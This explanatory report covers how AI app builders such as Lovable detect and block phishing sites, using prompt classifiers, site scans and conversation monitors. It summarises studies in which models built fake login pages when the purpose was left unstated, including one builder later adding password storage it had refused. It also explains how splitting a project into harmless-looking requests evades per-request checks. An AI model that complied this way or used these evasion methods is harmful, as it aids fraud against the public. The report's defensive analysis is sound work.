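# Refusing harmful requests or removing published sites: how AI app builders stop abuse

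## How AI app builders work and where abuse can be stopped

An AI app builder is an online service in which an AI agent writes the code for a website or app from a user's plain-language description. In most cases, the company that runs the service also puts the result online and gives it its own web address. Examples include Lovable (based in Stockholm), Replit, Bubble and v0 (owned by the hosting company Vercel). Some builders accept a picture instead of a description. *VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025) describes platforms that use a screenshot to rebuild an entire site, from home page to shopping cart.

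People with no training in programming use AI app builders to make online shops, internal tools and much else. Criminals use them to make phishing sites, which imitate a trusted organisation to collect passwords, card details or other secrets. The company operating a builder can refuse the request while the AI is generating the site. It can also scan published sites and take the malicious ones down. How well either method works depends a good deal on what the company can see at that stage.

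### The fake UPS page

In June 2025, the email security company Proofpoint observed a phishing campaign that impersonated the parcel carrier UPS. Nearly 3,500 messages led recipients to a fake UPS page on Lovable, according to Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*. The page asked for personal information, card details and text-message codes, then posted the answers to a Telegram channel.

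At the time, any Lovable user could copy projects made on free accounts, including the one behind this page, and ask the AI to change the branding and Telegram details for a new campaign. Lovable removed the project after Proofpoint reported it. Proofpoint did not publish the requests that produced the page, so it is unknown how openly its maker stated the purpose.

### What the operator can see at each stage

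Users need an account to start a project, and Lovable's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists the data the company holds on each account holder: name, email address, IP address, approximate location, device identifiers, and payment and fraud signals from its payment processor. The company holds less data on free users because they make no payments. In 2025 Lovable's free plan included hosting and allowed five prompts a day, and Proofpoint noted that a single prompt could be long enough to produce a full website.

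At the request stage, the operator receives the full text of every message and passes it to whichever company supplies the AI model. On a first request, the operator has little else to judge by, since no code or page exists yet. A request for a parcel-tracking page with a payment form could come from a courier firm, a design student or a thief.

As the agent works, the operator gains access to the code, which reveals more than the request. The code shows which fields a form contains and where their contents go when a visitor submits it. In the UPS case, the finished app combined the carrier's branding with a card form that sent its contents to a Telegram channel. Many honest apps contain one of these elements, but the combination is much harder to explain. However, the operator may never have all the code. When Rubín and colleagues tried several free builders, they got convincing imitations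 of known brands' designs, but not the code that carries stolen data away. That would have had to come later, from a paid plan or from another AI tool working on a downloaded copy.

During the build, the user sees a preview, a live version of the app beside the chat. The operator can now inspect the page as well as the code. Lovable already has a tool that could do this, since its agent can open a project in a real browser, click the buttons and fill in the forms when a user asks for a test. The preview is private unless the user shares it, so a page can reach outsiders before its owner publishes it. Anyone with a shared link can open the working version without a Lovable account, and on the Free and Pro plans the link lasts seven days.

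Publishing a Lovable project takes two clicks. Lovable copies the project's current version to an address ending in lovable.app and serves that copy until the user publishes again. Publication is a convenient time to inspect the page because the operator has a fixed version of it, along with its code and address. The address alone can be evidence of abuse. Caffeine, another AI app builder, screens domain names for brand impersonation before users can register them through the service.

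Lovable's publishing dialog runs a "Quick scan" for security flaws in the user's own app, such as faulty database rules and risky dependencies. The scan is meant to protect the app and its data from attackers. It does not protect visitors from a dishonest owner, and a competently built phishing page could pass with no findings. By default, users can publish even if the scan finds flaws.

Once the site is live, the operator can also observe traffic. As of late 2026, Lovable's analytics count visits from publication and record which pages people open, which sites sent them, and their countries and device types. The analytics don't store visitors' IP addresses, and the project's owner can turn the feature off. Visit counts are weak evidence of abuse, since a sudden rise looks much the same whether a newsletter or a phishing email caused it.

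The data that visitors type into an app is even harder for the operator to use. Under Lovable's privacy policy, an app's owner is responsible for the data the app collects, and Lovable processes it only on the owner's behalf. In the UPS case, the app sent the card details to Telegram. Lovable could not see the messages that brought victims to the page, because they went through another company's form service. Proofpoint could see them because it monitors email.

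Replit similarly monitors its platform for abuse signals and anomalies, while users are responsible for the contents of their apps.

### Four kinds of check

An operator can place checks at four points on this path.

| Check | When it runs | Main evidence | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-time check | While the user is asking and the AI is generating | The words of the request and any code so far | Refusal |
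| Publish-time check | When the user publishes, before or just as the site goes live | The finished project and its address | Publication fails, or the site comes down at once |
| Post-deployment scan | After publication, usually at intervals | The live site | Takedown: the host removes the site |
| Account-level check | At any stage | Sign-up details, payment signals, past projects | Suspension of the account |

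Builders run several of these together. Caffeine passes every message through classifiers, which are programs that sort text into acceptable and suspect, and periodically scans live apps. Lovable told Proofpoint that in July 2025, the month after the UPS campaign, it had introduced real-time detection during prompting and a daily scan of published projects, and that it planned further account checks for that autumn. *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025) describes the same pairing from inside the company. An automated system tests content against more than a dozen Lovable policies and blocks what fails, while staff take down live sites that break the rules.

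Guardio, an outside security company, runs newly created Lovable sites through its detection engine. Andriushchenko, Lovable's head of security, says in the announcement that this happens to every site "as it's published". Guardio says this lets Lovable remove malicious sites before visitors reach them. The announcement doesn't include the time between publication and verdict, so it is unclear whether the check finishes before the site goes live or shortly afterwards.

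Action against an account reaches furthest because it can stop a person's next project as well as the current one. Caffeine reserves it for clear, repeated violations and says that accidentally triggering the filter doesn't affect an account. Lovable lets people request human review of a suspension and appeal it.

Refusing and scanning differ mainly in when they act and what evidence they use. A refusal comes before any harm, since victims have no page to visit, but it relies only on evidence of intent. That evidence is often poor, because criminals have good reason to describe their projects in innocent words, and Caffeine concedes on its help page that its classifiers evaluate "patterns in text, not intent".

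A scan checks the finished page, so it often doesn't require inferring what the maker intended. Lovable's *Platform Rules* (2026) classify published one-to-one copies of known sites, with real names and logos, as malicious and subject to removal. A scanner can test for that by comparing the page with the original and checking who owns the address. However, the page is already public when it is scanned. If scans run daily, a site published just after one scan can collect card numbers for most of a day before the next.

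Checking pages at publication avoids part of this trade-off, because the platform can review a finished page before the public sees it. This check does not cover pages shared only as previews.

### How a check can be wrong

A check produces a false positive when it refuses a legitimate request or removes a legitimate site, and a false negative when it lets a malicious one through. The UPS page was a false negative for whatever checks Lovable had in June 2025, because the project came down only after an outside company reported it.

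A mistaken takedown harms the user more than a mistaken refusal. If Caffeine refuses a request by mistake, the user loses no credits and can rephrase it at once. A mistaken takedown puts a working site offline, perhaps one with customers. Lovable's help page *Project Blocked/Taken Down* has an entry for owners of legitimate projects that the company has flagged as phishing. They must send the project's address and explain what it does, and Lovable says it will restore projects it flagged in error.

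Two more terms help in judging the figures operators publish. The base rate is the share of all the requests or sites a check examines that are malicious. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, and it depends heavily on the base rate. If nearly all of a builder's users are honest, a large part of what a check flags may be innocent even if it rarely flags an honest project, because honest projects far outnumber malicious ones. If the same check is used where abuse is common, such as on sites that outsiders have already reported, most of its flags will probably be right.

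High precision can also hide many misses. An operator that removed only the crudest copies of bank login pages might be right every time and still leave most phishing sites online. A count of blocked projects alone doesn't show how many honest users the check stopped or how many criminals got past it.

### What a host can remove

Lovable could take the UPS page down because it hosted the page. Vercel had the same control over sites built with v0. In *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, Bordjiba and De la Hoz (2025) found imitation sign-in pages whose logos and other resources were hosted on Vercel's own infrastructure, and Vercel restricted access to the sites. A builder can also take down a site that uses a custom domain, as long as the builder still hosts it. Outsiders can help find these sites. In its *Phishing/Fraud Report*, Lovable invites them to submit addresses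 and says it acts within 24 hours on confirmed violations.

Removing one site does not remove its copies. Other users could copy the UPS project and ask for new colours and a different company name without ever asking for a phishing page. Lovable has since restricted copying. It made new projects private to the user's workspace by default from 6 November 2025 and abolished public projects on 22 April 2026. Owners can still let anyone with a link copy a project, but this setting is off by default. A copy starts unpublished, so its new owner has to go through the publication step again. However, Lovable's documentation says that copies survive when the original's owner closes off access. These copies remain on Lovable's systems, where the company could search for the same code.

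Once users export a site's code, the operator cannot control that copy. Lovable users on every plan can synchronise a project with an outside code repository, and paying users can download it as a file. They can then run the site on their own servers or another company's. Lovable warns customers that it "cannot monitor or debug" infrastructure it does not control. The warning is about technical support, but the same limit applies to abuse. Lovable can delete the copy at the lovable.app address, but the exported copy stays online until its new host takes it down.

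Lovable explains that an app on another host may still depend on Lovable for its database, sign-in system or calls to AI models. The company could cut off those services to disable parts of a malicious site whose pages it cannot delete, but it has no control over a site that uses none of them.

If code leaves the builder before publication, the publish-time check and post-deployment scan have no site to inspect. The operator can act only while the user is still working in the editor, through a prompt-time check or action against the account. Bordjiba and De la Hoz also found public code repositories that offer direct clones of v0, along with guides to making similar tools. Someone who runs one of these tools themselves doesn't depend on a builder's operator and can leave out the checks.

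## Refusing a request while the site is being generated

A prompt-time check on an AI app builder can have four layers. The AI model's developer may have trained it to refuse some requests. The builder's operator can add written instructions, which the model receives along with the user's request. The operator can also run two classifiers, one on the request and one on the code the model writes. Builders combine these layers differently, and a later layer may block a request that an earlier one allowed.

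### Refusal trained into the model

Developers usually train a model on a collection of harmful requests until it refuses them and similar ones. The model's response to each new request then depends on the whole conversation, including any screenshots. The same network writes both pages and refusals, with no separate step to decide between them. The user may see a bare apology, an offer of something safer, or a page with parts missing.

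This variety makes refusals hard to count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, mainly measures "safe completion", the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. A model can pass that test by producing a harmless substitute instead of refusing.

Trained refusal works best when the request itself reveals the harm. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested six models with 40 requests each for messages aimed at older people. Ten requests asked for phishing outright, ten asked for a suspicious message without mentioning a crime, and the other 20 used two different methods to get around refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests of one or more types.

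Openly stated intent did not guarantee a refusal. Meta's AI wrote a phishing email for the study even though the request said the goal was to scam people for money. Other requests were neutral, and one asked for a message in which a grandchild in trouble begs a grandparent for money. The study counted any such message as a failure of the safeguards, although the request contained no proof of fraud. Heiding and Lermen note that malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form. The messages could do harm, since 12 of 108 older volunteers clicked a link in at least one of the AI-written emails. The study did not cover websites.

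### Instructions from the builder

An operator can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. These instructions might tell the model not to reproduce a bank's login page, or to ask the purpose of any request that names a well-known company. The model still decides how to respond, so the user sees the same kind of refusal as before, or perhaps a question.

Such instructions can help. Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, claude.ai. According to its *System Card* (2026), the site's safety instructions helped the model handle harmful requests better, both in single messages and in longer conversations.

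Users may persuade the model to ignore its instructions. This is now difficult with at least one recent model, as GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of attempts in OpenAI's automated tests to override instructions that ranked above the user's. But a rule against impersonation doesn't help when the model fails to recognise an impersonation. The operator could write a broader rule, such as refusing every login page that carries a company's name, but the model would then also refuse companies building their own sites.

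### A classifier on the request

A request classifier is a separate program that reads the user's message before the main model acts on it. It returns a verdict or a score, and the operator decides what score is high enough to stop the request. Caffeine's message filter is a request classifier.

The user usually sees a notice that the service has blocked the request, but a service can instead pass the request to a less capable model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards did this with flagged requests on certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that users received a message when the weaker model took over. An app builder could handle suspected phishing the same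 way, although a weaker model may still be able to write a login page.

A model that can recognise phishing may still produce it when asked, so a separate classifier can still be useful. In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) had five open models, which anyone can download and run, label 70,015 requests as phishing or legitimate. One of them, Phi-3, missed fewer than 1% of the phishing requests. When asked to carry out a sample of these requests, it produced usable phishing material in 82% of the tests that concerned websites.

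The labelling instructions may explain part of this gap. They defined phishing at length and told the models to choose "phishing" when in doubt, whereas a model that is only asked to build a page gets no such guidance. Caution also led to false positives. Llama 3.1, the most resistant model in the website tests, produced usable material in only 2.5% of them, but as a labeller it wrongly marked about 26% of legitimate requests as phishing. Many of the labellers' false positives were requests about recognising or preventing phishing.

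Mishra and colleagues then trained five small classifiers on the labelled requests. The best one matched the labels 98.27% of the time. An operator could place a classifier like this in front of any model without changing the model.

The results would probably be worse on a real app builder. Half of the requests in the dataset were phishing, a far higher share than an operator is likely to see. If one request in a thousand were malicious and the error rate stayed the same, the classifier would flag about 17 honest requests for each malicious one it caught. The data may also have made the task too easy. GPT-4o mini wrote the phishing requests about websites and Grok wrote the legitimate requests, so the classifiers may have learned partly to tell the two AI models' writing styles apart. The dataset also excluded requests longer than 512 characters, and people often give app builders much longer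 descriptions.

### A classifier on the generated code

The last layer checks the code the model has written, including form fields and data destinations that were not in the request. This check can use fixed rules, or a second AI model can compare the code with the operator's policies. The user may see generation stop partway, or find the project blocked.

In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 models build imitations of well-known login pages. The brand's name appeared as text in 84.4% of the working pages, but a recognisable logo appeared in only 18.2%. A detector that relied on logos flagged only 15.5% of the pages. The researchers recommend that detectors give more weight to a brand's name when it appears beside a sign-in or payment form. That advice suits an app builder, which can search the code for names before anyone sees the page.

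Another of their signals is that AI-written pages tended to specify spacing and borders but leave out the detailed font settings found on real company sites. A browser or mail filter could use this as a hint that AI made a suspicious page, but it would be much less useful to an AI app builder, where AI also makes the legitimate pages.

Many legitimate apps let people sign in with Google or pay with PayPal, so a rule that flags every page with a brand name and a form would flag them too. A classifier has to distinguish pages that claim to belong to the company from pages that only use its service. Checking where the data goes is not always enough, because a phishing page can store passwords in the same kind of database that an honest app uses for its accounts.

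The code can also change after the check. A user can ask for a plain login page, then add a company's name and logo by hand. The operator has to run the classifier again after each change, or check the final version when the user publishes it.

### PhishGen's tests of 14 models

PhishGen mainly tests the first layer. Ji and colleagues sent their requests directly to the models, so no app builder's instructions or classifiers applied. Four of the models were commercial, six were small open models, and four were "uncensored" models, which are open models without the usual restrictions on harmful requests.

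The targets were the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and the US bank Wells Fargo. Some requests described the page only in words, and others included a screenshot or the real page's HTML, the code that defines its contents. The researchers also reworded the requests many times, partly to get past refusals. This produced 518 requests per brand for each model that accepts images and 296 for each text-only model. The four uncensored models, all text-only, received a second set that used the word "phishing".

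The researchers sent 30,192 requests in total and got answers to 29,217 (96.8%). The table shows how the models differed. The ranges in the second and third columns span the lowest to highest results across the four brands, and the uncensored models' figures exclude requests containing the word "phishing".

| Model | Requests answered | Pages with the brand's name | Pages that stored credentials |
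|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 75.9–87.6% | 2.7–22.9% | 34% |
| GPT 4.1 | 92.3–100% | 79.0–100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98.6–99.6% | 96.3–98.4% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.8–100% | 69.2–92.8% | 79% |
| Six small open models | 79.9–100% | 68.4–96.3% | 4–50%, depending on the model |
| Four uncensored models | 98.3–100% | 72.6–96.8% | 9–29%, depending on the model |

GPT 5 produced 390 of the 975 refusals. It answered requests involving Facebook most often and those involving Wells Fargo least often, with PayPal only slightly above Wells Fargo. A single refusal rate for "phishing" would therefore hide a large difference between requests involving a social network and those involving a bank.

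Of the answers, 28,121 displayed as proper web pages. The researchers then tested whether each page could steal a password. An automated browser opened the page, typed in made-up credentials and submitted the form, and the researchers checked whether the credentials ended up in a file. Only 10,889 pages, or 38.7%, passed this test.

Most failures were ordinary coding faults. On 7,061 pages, the server accepted the form but saved nothing. On another 4,028, submitting the form got no response, and 1,859 pages had no form at all. The uncensored models almost never refused, but they wrote poor code. Even with requests containing the word "phishing", none of them exceeded a 45.4% success rate for any brand.

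For comparison, Ji and colleagues examined 64 phishing kits, which are ready-made bundles of files that criminals use to set up phishing sites, and found that 37 (57.8%) were functional. GPT 4.1, Llama 4 and Gemini all did better. A model is dangerous for an operator if it both complies with harmful requests and writes good code, and app builders have good reason to choose models that write good code.

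An app builder would probably raise the success rate further. In the study, each model was asked to write the page and its server code, and nobody repaired the result by hand. App builders often supply a working database, and an agent such as Lovable's can test a form in a browser. Those features help with the step that failed most often in the study.

The pages looked less impressive. The researchers had 61 people compare them with the originals, and the average similarity rating was 2.02 out of 5. GPT 4.1 averaged 3.05 and GPT 5 only 2.20. Screenshots improved the ratings, which matters for builders that accept pictures.

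### What the 96.8% figure means

In PhishGen, "answered" means that the model produced output instead of an outright refusal, not that it knowingly agreed to build a phishing site. Only 4,736 of the requests contained the word "phishing", and all of those went to uncensored models. GPT 5 and the other commercial models received requests for a site that resembled a brand's and had a login form that saved what people entered, which is much the same as what a student practising web design might ask for.

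The figure shows that training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection when the user leaves out the purpose, as criminals have good reason to do. It does not measure how often the same models would refuse an openly criminal request.

The results also reflect what a persistent user could produce. After inspecting the first pages, the researchers marked 9,383 for regeneration because of problems such as faulty layouts or missing brand elements. They tightened the prompts and generated those pages again. The published figures use the revised set, so a person who tries only once might get a worse page.

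### Partial compliance

GPT 5's results are the clearest example of partial compliance, in which a model carries out part of a request and leaves out the part that looks harmful. It answered most requests, and every answer displayed as a proper website, but when Ji and colleagues inspected the pages, they found mostly generic login pages. Only 11 of the 402 pages it produced for PayPal contained the brand's name.

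In 347 cases, GPT 5 also left out the theft, and the server code redirected the visitor to another address without saving the password. The researchers suggest that this may have been a way of suppressing the harmful step, but they do not claim to know the cause. It could also have been a coding error.

Partial compliance is hard to classify as a success or failure of the safeguard. A page with no brand is a poor imitation of PayPal, so counting every answered request as a success for the criminal overstates the danger. But a generic page still gives the user a working layout, and they can add the company's name and logo in a minute without asking the model for anything suspicious.

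A builder can also create the page but refuse to help with the rest of the scheme. In Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (April 2025), a test of ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable, the testers asked for a scheme that would text people and lead them to a fake Microsoft login page. Lovable built the page and put it online, but declined to help with the messages or with storing the stolen data. Later in the test, it built the storage it had earlier refused to provide, along with a dashboard for viewing the passwords.

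An incomplete result can confuse users more than a refusal does. An honest customer who gets a login page without the company's logo may think the builder made a mistake. An explanation would help that customer, but a criminal would also learn from it which part triggered the safeguard.

### Models of late 2026

Newer models have replaced those in PhishGen. The model labeled "GPT 5" in the study was a version of GPT-5.1 from November 2025, and the other commercial models dated from earlier that year. No Claude model generated pages for the study.

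Results for later models are mostly encouraging, but they cover more kinds of misuse than fake login pages. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when working as an agent. Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests. In separate tests designed to obtain help with cyberattacks that OpenAI prohibits, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These rates cannot be compared directly with GPT 5's rate on PhishGen because PhishGen's requests are more ambiguous.

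OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse requests more readily from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The decision to refuse can then depend on evidence about the account as well as the conversation.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests of all kinds somewhat more often. It was also more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This matters for phishing because a user can easily claim to work for the company whose page they want to copy.

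In cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. An app builder that switches to a newer model may therefore change how often it accepts harmful requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones, even if it leaves its own instructions and classifiers alone.

### Guardio's 2025 scores and Lovable's response

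Guardio's test is now mainly of historical interest, but it is one of the few to include an app builder, Lovable. On a scale where 10 meant highly resistant to abuse, ChatGPT scored 8, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8.

Testers at Guardio Labs posed as a beginner with no technical skills who wanted to steal Microsoft passwords. They opened free accounts and followed the same decision tree with each service, choosing each scripted follow-up according to whether the service had refused or answered. Some follow-ups tried to overcome a refusal, while others asked the service to improve the page, hide it from detection, host it, collect the stolen data or write text messages for the scam. The testers awarded up to 380 points for how far the service complied and how useful its output would be to a criminal. They then converted the total to a ten-point scale and reversed it, so that a higher score meant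 the service was more resistant to abuse.

ChatGPT and Claude both refused the opening request but complied after a follow-up, and each received 25 of the 50 points for that stage. Lovable complied at once and received all 50. Claude gave much more help than ChatGPT in the later stages, which accounts for much of the difference between their final scores.

Guardio's scores reflect both whether a tool complies and how capable it is, so they are not refusal rates. Lovable received 19 of 20 points for hosting because it automatically puts its pages online, while ChatGPT received four for suggesting some beginner-friendly hosting services. A builder that was excellent at refusing harmful requests would still offer hosting, and a chatbot that couldn't write a decent page would look safer than it was. Guardio also tested only one scenario, and it sells protection against this kind of scam.

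The test came two months before the UPS campaign and three months before Lovable introduced real-time detection during prompting. By August 2025, Lovable was also checking content against its own policies, and Andriushchenko said this blocked about 1,000 projects a day. Lovable's score of 1.8 predates these changes, so it is not a reliable measure of the service in late 2026.

### Why a builder has less to go on than a chatbot

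When someone asks a chatbot for a phishing email, the chatbot has to write the deception itself, including the claim that the email is from a bank and a reason to click. But a phishing page may have only a logo, two input boxes and a button, and the lie that brings people to it may be in a message that the app builder never handles.

Login forms, payment pages and brand styling are also common in legitimate requests. Nearly every online shop takes payments, most internal tools require a password, and companies want their own colours and logos on both. Under the labelling rules in Mishra and colleagues' study, a normal login form is legitimate and an imitation of a real brand is phishing. To tell the two apart, a builder often needs to know who is making the request.

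Copying an existing site is a stronger warning sign, but it is also ambiguous. In PhishGen, requests that described the page only in general words drew 82 refusals, while the same number of requests with the real page's HTML attached drew 352. The models apparently treated the original code as evidence of imitation. But people also upload existing pages to redesign their own sites, and some builders advertise the ability to recreate a site from a screenshot, so an operator that treated every upload as suspicious would block legitimate uses.

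The operator has some evidence beyond the words of a request, such as the account's email address. It could allow a request for a bank's login page when the user has a verified address at that bank. This would help the bank's staff, but an outside design agency working for the bank would have to prove its connection in some other way.

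## Harmful projects split into harmless-looking requests

Task splitting means dividing a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. It weakens any prompt-time check applied to one request at a time, because no single message contains enough evidence to justify a refusal. For example, the operator can learn very little from a request for a sign-in form or a change to a page's colours.

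Honest users of AI app builders also start with a rough page and improve it over many messages, so an operator can't treat a series of small requests as suspicious. A criminal who builds a site this way may not even be trying to evade a check, since this is how people normally use the product.

A Chinese state-sponsored group divided a hacking operation into tasks that each looked legitimate to Claude, and its activity went unnoticed until it had continued long enough to trigger detection, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

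In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much splitting helps an attacker. They gave nine AI models two harmful projects, one of them a phishing kit. When a single request contained the whole project, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs on average. The rate rose to 26% when the steps were sent one after another in a single conversation, and to 37.4% when each step had its own conversation. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the work became more spread out. Splitting made no meaningful difference for at least two of the models.

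### What an operator can judge together

An operator can respond by judging more than one request at once. Each larger unit adds evidence, but also leaves something out.

| Unit | Evidence it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The latest message | A purpose that emerges over several messages |
| Conversation | Earlier messages and the AI's replies | Edits made by hand, and work in other conversations |
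| Project | All the code so far, whoever wrote it | Parts kept in other projects |
| Account | Other projects, earlier refusals, sign-up and payment details | Work under other accounts |
| Linked accounts | Similar requests or shared details across accounts | Work on other services |

The project is especially useful to an app builder because users normally leave their code in it, along with any edits they make by hand. Chatbot users can combine the answers they get somewhere else.

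### Adding up weak evidence

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that 0.5% of projects are malicious, and that each of five steps is four times as common in malicious projects as in honest ones. Before any of the steps, the odds that a project is malicious are 1 to 199. The first step raises the odds to 4 to 199, or about 2%, so an operator that blocked every project that took the first step would be wrong about 98 times in 100.

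If the steps are independent, each further step multiplies the odds by four again. The steps are independent if honest projects with one step are no more likely than other honest projects to have another, and the same is true among malicious projects.

| Steps observed | Odds, malicious to honest | Probability that the project is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4 to 199 | 2% |
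| 2 | 16 to 199 | 7% |
| 3 | 64 to 199 | 24% |
| 4 | 256 to 199 | 56% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 199 | 84% |

In practice, the steps in a project are correlated. An honest shop with customer accounts needs a sign-in form, a place to store the accounts, a way to reset passwords and its own branding. Once the operator knows about the form, the other steps add much less evidence about whether the project is harmful.

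In the extreme case, every project that includes the first step also includes the other four. The five steps together are then no stronger evidence than the first alone, and the probability stays at 2%. In a milder case, each later step might be only 1.5 times as common in malicious projects once the operator has taken the earlier ones into account. The five steps together then raise the odds by a factor of about 20, to a probability of about 9%.

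Dependence between steps can also raise the figure when honest projects rarely combine them, as with the fake UPS page's branding, card form and Telegram channel. An operator would therefore do better to count how often whole combinations occur in honest and malicious projects than to multiply the figures for separate steps, though this requires many confirmed malicious projects.

Even if the 84% were right, waiting for all five steps before flagging a project would miss about two-thirds of malicious projects. Suppose each step appears in 80% of malicious projects and 20% of honest ones, again independently. Out of 100,000 projects, 500 would be malicious, and only about 164 of those would contain all five steps. About 32 honest projects would contain them too, so most of the flagged projects would be malicious.

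### An early classifier for phishing requests

Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues (2023), in *From Chatbots to PhishBots?*, tested whether a classifier could recognise phishing from a series of requests. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write 258 collections of requests, averaging about nine each, that would together produce a phishing site. They also generated 258 harmless collections. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to label requests as phishing or benign, and tested it in three ways:

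- On single requests, it was 94% accurate.
- On whole collections, it was 92–93% accurate, depending on whether the researchers had trained it on single requests or on collections.
- On growing subsets, in which each new request joined the ones before it, it was 96% accurate.

The third test is the closest to live use, and it produced the study's headline figure of 96% for website requests. A check on the whole collection would come too late, because by then the user would already have the page.

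These results are weaker evidence about task splitting than they seem. The classifier did almost as well on single requests as on subsets, so most of the phishing requests were recognisable on their own. Two researchers had labelled each request by its content, counting some technical functions as phishing and things like fonts as benign. A request that looked harmless would probably have been labelled benign, even if it came from a phishing collection. The three tests also used different sets of examples, so the extra context may not explain the rise from 94% to 96%.

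Repeated checks also increase the chance of wrongly flagging an honest user. In the subset test, precision and the share of phishing caught were both 96%, which implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of benign subsets. If an operator ran it after each of nine requests and the errors were independent, it would flag about 31% of honest projects at least once. The real figure would be lower because each subset repeats most of the previous one, but probably still above 4%.

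### Monitors that read the whole conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on simulated work by AI agents. The tests included 582 transcripts in which a user had split a harmful goal into smaller requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the split tasks, while two that read the full history caught 94% and 96%.

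The monitors were much worse at timing their alarms. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each transcript from the agent's first harmful act to the completion of the user's goal. Even the best set-up raised its first alarm within that stretch in only half of the split tasks. Almost all the mistimed alarms came too early, often during harmless preparatory steps. An early alarm about a criminal's project might help an app builder's operator, but the operator would have little evidence to justify a refusal at that stage.

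Context can also reduce false alarms. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The detector flagged a conversation if any turn triggered an alarm. When it checked each turn alone, it flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. When it checked the user's accumulated messages, those figures fell to 22% and 4.2%. A 22% false alarm rate is still too high for an operator to refuse every flagged conversation.

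Other detectors have much lower false-positive rates. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) uses a formula that adds up evidence from suspicious phrases across a conversation. The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. Many of the false alarms came from role-play and creative writing. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), Hu, Salih and colleagues reduced each turn to a compact summary and trained a small model to read the summaries together. On 14,038 conversations, their detector had half the false-positive rate of Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative they tested.

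Such monitors can be fast. *DeepContext* (2026) describes a small detector that updates its record of a conversation in 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 1,430 milliseconds for Granite Guardian, a larger safety model. The longer delay would be a nuisance in live chat, but it may matter less on an app builder, where users already wait for the agent to write code. *DeepContext* also reports a few false positives in which the detector seemed to misclassify complex technical instructions as an attack. This could be a serious weakness on a service where most conversations are technical.

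Jailbreak tests only roughly indicate how well an AI app builder handles harmful web projects split into harmless-looking requests. This is because a jailbreak usually leads up to something the model would refuse if asked directly, but a user who builds a phishing site in pieces may never ask for such a thing.

### From test data to real traffic

These detectors may be less accurate on real traffic, where attacks are rarer. In the *Peak + Accumulation* test, about 5.5% of conversations were attacks, and about 82% of the flagged conversations were attacks. If only 0.5% of conversations were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, about 28% of the flagged conversations would be attacks. At that rate, the 96% classifier from 2023 would do worse, with about eight false alarms for each phishing project it caught.

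Operators can correct for this if they know their own base rate. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a service where harassment appeared in only 0.88% of conversations. To get enough examples, the researchers oversampled conversations that an earlier check had flagged, then reweighted the results to match real traffic.

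Thresholds may not carry over from one dataset to another either. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors that keep a running risk score for each conversation. With a threshold chosen on one research dataset, one detector flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample. With new thresholds set on different data, the false-positive rate on about 1,000 ordinary chats ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the detector and the data.

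A detector's measured accuracy depends as much on the harmless examples in the test as on the attacks. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 real harmless chats of similar length. It concluded that tests built on clean, synthetic harmless prompts overstate a detector's accuracy. In Saha Roy and colleagues' study, AI models wrote both the phishing requests and the harmless ones, so the study's 96% is probably higher than an operator would get with real customers, who change their minds, paste in old code and write half-finished sentences.

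### Monitors that follow the account

A user can start a new conversation at any time, so some monitors keep a record for each account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested one that saved up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests. Whenever the user sent a new request, a language model read the saved ones and judged the user based on all of them together.

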